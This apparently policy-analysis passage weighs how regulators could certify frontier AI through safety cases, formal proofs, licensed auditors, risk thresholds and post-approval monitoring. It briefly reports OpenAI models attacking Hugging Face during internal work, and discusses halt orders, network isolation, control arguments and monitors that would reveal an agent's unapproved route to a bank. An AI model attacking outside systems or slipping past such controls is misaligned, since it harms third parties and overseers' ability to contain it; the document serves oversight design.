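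According to *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, 卜's Chinese summary of OpenAI's guidelines, the written case for a training run must cover the model's training, containment and monitoring. Another employee then writes a dissenting report that looks for gaps and separately estimates the risk, and the training team must answer it. Each senior leader who reviews the case can veto the run. Training pauses automatically if nobody responds to a high-priority alert in time, and a newly discovered flaw that undermines the case triggers a plan to pause every affected run.

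In November OpenAI published its safeguards for research, use by its own staff, and release. According to its *Managing frontier AI risk*, frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can stop a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order.

That last promise would make a good formal specification because it concerns ordinary software and a clock. A proof could show that no output leaves the system more than 35 seconds after the order, but not that 35 seconds is fast enough. If 700 agents, about as many as attacked Hugging Face in July, each wrote 50 tokens a second, they could produce more than 1.2 million tokens in that time.

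### What aviation authorities accept

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has worked on approving neural networks for several years. Its 2024 concept paper, *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 Machine Learning Applications*, covers systems that assist people or work with them as a team, but not systems that act with little supervision. In November 2025 the agency proposed more formal specifications based on this work.

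Suppose a manufacturer wants a network that finds the runway in a camera image and shows the pilot where it is. Under EASA's approach, the manufacturer would go through roughly these steps:

1. Define the conditions in which the network may operate, such as daylight, dry weather and certain types of runway.
2. Show that the training and test images represent those conditions, and keep the two sets separate.
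3. Train the network, then measure its errors and its stability when the images change slightly.
4. Convert the network into the version that runs on the aircraft's computer, and test that version as well.
5. Monitor the system in service and have a safe response ready for when conditions fall outside the approved set.

EASA wants a justified bound on how much worse the network could perform on new images than on the test images. With 100,000 independent test images, for example, a standard inequality gives 95% confidence that the true error rate is within about 0.43 percentage points of the measured rate. This margin is far too wide to support a claim of one failure in a billion flight hours, so the manufacturer also needs other safeguards, such as checking the network's output against satellite navigation.

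Since 2011, an aviation industry standard has allowed manufacturers to replace some tests of ordinary software with formal proofs. In 2023, EASA and Collins Aerospace published a study of formal methods for a network that estimates how long a mechanical bearing will last. One natural requirement is that signs of greater wear must never increase the predicted life. A verifier can check this for every input in a stated range, even though nobody can prove that the prediction is accurate.

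This system is easier to approve than a chatbot because it has a single job, engineers can describe its operating conditions, and the guidance assumes that the network stops learning before approval. None of these holds for a general-purpose model that a company updates every week.

### Who writes the specification

A developer that writes the specification can leave out the hardest requirements, but if the regulator writes the whole specification, it will probably fit no actual product and soon be out of date.

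An AI regulator could divide the work with developers, as happens in aviation. The regulator would publish a short list of required properties, such as "after a halt order, the model produces no further output" or "the model reaches the internet only through the approved filter". The developer would translate each into formal logic for its own system, because only the developer knows how the parts connect. The regulator would then have to approve the translation.

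Someone also has to look for what both sides missed. In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) recommend that an independent group write a "risk case" against every safety case, in effect putting the system on trial. The idea comes from the inquiry into the crash of a Nimrod, a British military aircraft that had a safety case. For a formal specification, the reviewers could try to design a system that meets every written requirement but is still obviously dangerous. If they succeed, the specification needs more work.

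OpenAI's dissenting report serves a similar purpose, but its writer works for the same company as the people who want the training run to continue, and an outsider would have less to lose by objecting. Where nobody can formalise a requirement, such as "do not help cause a pandemic", the regulator should ask for other evidence instead of accepting a proof of an easier requirement.

### Who checks the proof and its assumptions

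The regulator can easily check the deduction by running two independent proof checkers on the developer's files. The assumptions are harder to check because specialists have to examine them, and a developer that hires the specialists itself has a reason to choose lenient ones.

Auditors have raised this problem with the White House accord. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the AI auditors. A second auditor argues in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) that credible rules would also keep careless firms from undercutting careful ones. Both work for audit companies, which could benefit from rules that keep out newcomers. Their concern is still reasonable, because the accord doesn't stop a company from hiring the cheapest auditor who will approve its controls.

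The regulator could license the auditors, assign them to companies and pay them from a fee on the whole industry. Auditors would then have no commercial reason to please the company they inspect. They would also need access to a model's weights to check claims about them, but developers don't want the weights to leave their premises.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes one way to give outside assessors access. Four groups, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, work in a secure environment on the company's premises, under rules that cover conflicts of interest, disputes, publication, and a "cool off" period for assessors. A regulator could apply the same rules to inspectors it chooses itself.

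### When the model changes every week

Zhao, in *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment*, argues that a certification process lasting years cannot work for companies that deploy new models weekly or even daily. The EU code requires a new risk assessment at least every 12 months, according to the law firm BCLP, and more often if there is reason for concern. Suppose each weekly update has a one-in-1,000 chance of breaking an important safety property without anyone noticing. The chance that at least one of 52 updates does so is

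1 − 0.999^52 ≈ 5%

The best approach is to prove as much as possible about the parts of a system that don't change. For example, the proof about the payment program still holds however the agent is retrained. If the program itself changes, a computer can recheck the proof during the normal release process and block the update if the proof fails.

Zhao would extend this to other evidence. In his system, each safety claim is a record that contains the measured result, the conditions of the test and a digital fingerprint of the exact model tested. When a developer combines or retrains components, software works out which claims still hold and stops the release if a claim that the safety policy requires is missing.

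The rules for combining claims need care. In one of Zhao's examples, two models resist attack on 80% and 60% of test inputs, and he suggests that a "conservative" rule would rate a voting system built from them at 60%. But the models may be weak on different inputs. In the worst case, both resist attack on only 40% of inputs, and the combined system could fail on the other 60% if it resolves disagreements badly. An automated safety case that uses such a rule can repeat the mistake with every release.

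Regulators could also accept a short review for small changes. METR's (2025) template for company frameworks, based mainly on the EU code, lets companies rely partly on an earlier model's assessment for "similarly safe or safer models". Companies should compare each new version with the last one that was fully assessed. If they compared it only with last week's version, a loss of half a percentage point each week would look harmless, but would add up to 26 points in a year.

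### Whether internal use counts as deployment

A rule that applies only to products would not have covered the internal work during which OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face.

The AI Act is weak on models that have not been released. It excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, and its recitals suggest that a model used purely for internal processes may not count as being on the market. The White House accord does cover training. California requires large developers to send state officials summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, but it does not require proof. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during development for models with the most dangerous capabilities, whether or not the company plans to release them.

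Clymer and colleagues treat internal deployment, such as using a powerful model to automate AI research, as needing its own safety case. A workable rule could require developers to get approval before connecting a sufficiently capable model to the internet, giving it passwords or letting it run programs outside an isolated computer.

This would also apply the proof requirement to the software that isolates the model, where proofs are most useful. But inspectors would need regular access to secret research, and an approval process that took weeks would delay many harmless experiments.

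### Open-weight models

When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone with suitable computers can run the model, change it and remove its safeguards. The AI Act exempts many open-source models from some duties, but not those with systemic risk. The developer still has to decide what evidence would be meaningful after giving up control of the model.

| Evidence | After the developer updates the weights | After the weights become public |
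|---|---|---|
| Proof about a gatekeeper outside the model | Still valid | Users can run the model without the gatekeeper |
| Proof about the weights themselves | Has to be done again | Valid for exact copies, but not for retrained ones |
| Tests of what the model is able to do | Need at least partial repetition | Useful if the testers also retrained the model as an attacker would |
| Monitoring of users | Continues | Covers only copies that the developer runs |

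The approach in the third row is the most promising for models with open weights. Clymer and colleagues call it an inability argument, meaning an argument that the system could not cause a catastrophe even if people used it without restrictions. Testers first work out how somebody could do serious harm with the model, then choose simpler tasks that any such plan would require. They train the model on those tasks and check whether it still fails.

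An inability argument, which claims that a model isn't capable enough to cause the harm in question, is strong evidence of safety when the model is weak. The argument gets harder to make as models improve, and nobody can test every tool that users might later build around the weights. A regulator that required more than an inability argument would in practice forbid the most capable open-weight models, because no known proof would still hold after someone else retrained the model.

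### Moving abroad and proving something trivial

A company might avoid a strict rule by moving abroad. The EU's AI Act limits this by applying to any provider that places a model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based. But a developer could still train a dangerous model outside the EU and use it only internally.

Competition creates a similar problem even if nobody moves. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) summarises OpenAI's argument that a laboratory that holds back alone can lose ground to its rivals. The company wants developers to show adequate safeguards before passing each of a series of agreed capability levels, but leaves open where the first level should be and how to pass it. In September, OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* called for complementary national and international standards. Countries could start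 by recognising each other's proof files, because the validity of a deduction doesn't depend on where it is checked, even if governments disagree about the specification.

A developer could meet a proof requirement by proving something useless, such as that its chatbot never writes more than 500 tokens. The Future of Life Institute's tiers make this harder by naming the properties that a proof must cover. A regulator could also credit a proof only to the extent that it lowers an agreed estimate of risk.

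Suppose reviewers of the invoice agent estimate that the yearly chance of a large loss is at most 4% from oversized payments, 1% from a stolen password and 1% from a deceived employee, for a total of at most 6%. The proof about the payment program reduces the first figure to perhaps 0.1%, the chance that one of the proof's assumptions is false, and the total falls to at most 2.1%. The proof about the length of the chatbot's answers would leave the total at 6%, so regulators would give it no credit.

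### Risk thresholds that set capability limits

Several proposals would require more than a company's promise but less than a proof of safety. In *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024), Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung compare risk thresholds with capability thresholds. A risk threshold is the highest acceptable probability of a given harm. A capability threshold describes something a model must not be able to do, at least without further safeguards. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung consider risk thresholds better justified but much harder to evaluate reliably. They therefore recommend using risk thresholds to set capability thresholds, and then basing most decisions on capabilities.

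Suppose a regulator decides that a model may add at most one in 10,000 to the yearly probability of a deliberate pandemic. Experts estimate that ten groups a year will seek the model's help and that safeguards will stop 99% of such attempts. On average, 0.1 groups a year get help. That help may therefore raise a group's chance of success by at most x, where

0.1 × x = 0.0001

so x is 0.1 percentage points. The experts next have to judge which laboratory tasks a beginner could complete with the model's help if the model gave this much assistance. The developer can run that test in weeks, and has to add safeguards or stop if the beginners do too well.

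Unlike a one-off proof, this method works on existing models and covers harm that nobody can define mathematically. It also separates the public decision about acceptable risk from the technical decision about tests. Koessler and her colleagues think regulators are the most legitimate people to make the public decision. However, the method doesn't provide the guarantee that a proof would. If the safeguards stop only 90% of attempts, the same model poses ten times the permitted risk and still passes the test.

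The method also fails at very low thresholds. With Russell's threshold of one in 100 million, x would be one in ten million, and no experiment with human volunteers could detect a change that small.

### Proofs inside a safety case

To build a safety case, Clymer and colleagues have the developer list the unacceptable outcomes, justify its assumptions about how people will use the system, divide the system into parts, and then assess the risk from each part and from their interactions. Besides inability, they describe three kinds of argument:

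- **Control:** the system could cause a catastrophe if nothing restricted it, but its restrictions prevent this.
- **Trustworthiness:** the system could cause one, but reliably behaves as its developers intend.
- **Deference:** AI advisers that are at least as reliable as human experts judge the system to be safe.

Formal proof is most useful for control arguments. It can establish that a network filter blocks every connection not on a list, while testers investigate whether the model could do harm through the permitted ones. Proofs are currently of little use for trustworthiness arguments, because they would have to cover the behaviour of a frontier model. Clymer and colleagues expect developers to rely more on trustworthiness and deference as systems become more capable, so proof may support a smaller share of the safety case as the danger grows.

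They give 0.1% as an example of an acceptable probability of catastrophe over a stated period of deployment. If the period is one year, that is 100,000 times Russell's limit. They would set lower limits for worse outcomes, so their limit for extinction may be lower.

Unlike a single proof, a safety case lets reviewers see the whole system, including the parts that nobody can verify. But reviewers have to weigh different kinds of evidence together, and a long, well-written document can make a weak argument look strong. Regulators can reduce this danger by publishing in advance how they will judge a case, and by turning parts of it into fixed requirements once they have enough experience.

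### Monitoring after approval

NIST's advice to monitor and update AI systems continually is sensible even without the support of Vassilev's theorem. Clymer and colleagues propose that independent auditors keep checking whether a safety case still holds, and revoke the certificate if new evidence contradicts the case. Approval would also expire after a stated period, and the developer would then have to reapply.

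A monitoring team can respond to a new kind of attack that a one-off proof's assumptions left out, but it often learns of the attack only after somebody has used it. If a new way around the safeguards appears every 30 days and the company takes three days to find and block it, the system is open to attack 10% of the time. That may be tolerable for fraud, but not for instructions that help somebody start a pandemic.

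Monitoring also takes a lot of computing power. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) puts the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%. Once a proof about a small gatekeeper exists, continuing to use it takes almost no computing power.

The two methods work well together if the monitor checks the proof's assumptions. For the payment agent, a separate computer could compare the bank's records with the program's list of approved payments every evening. A payment that appears only in the bank's records would show that the agent had another route to the bank, and the regulator could suspend the certificate until the company found that route.
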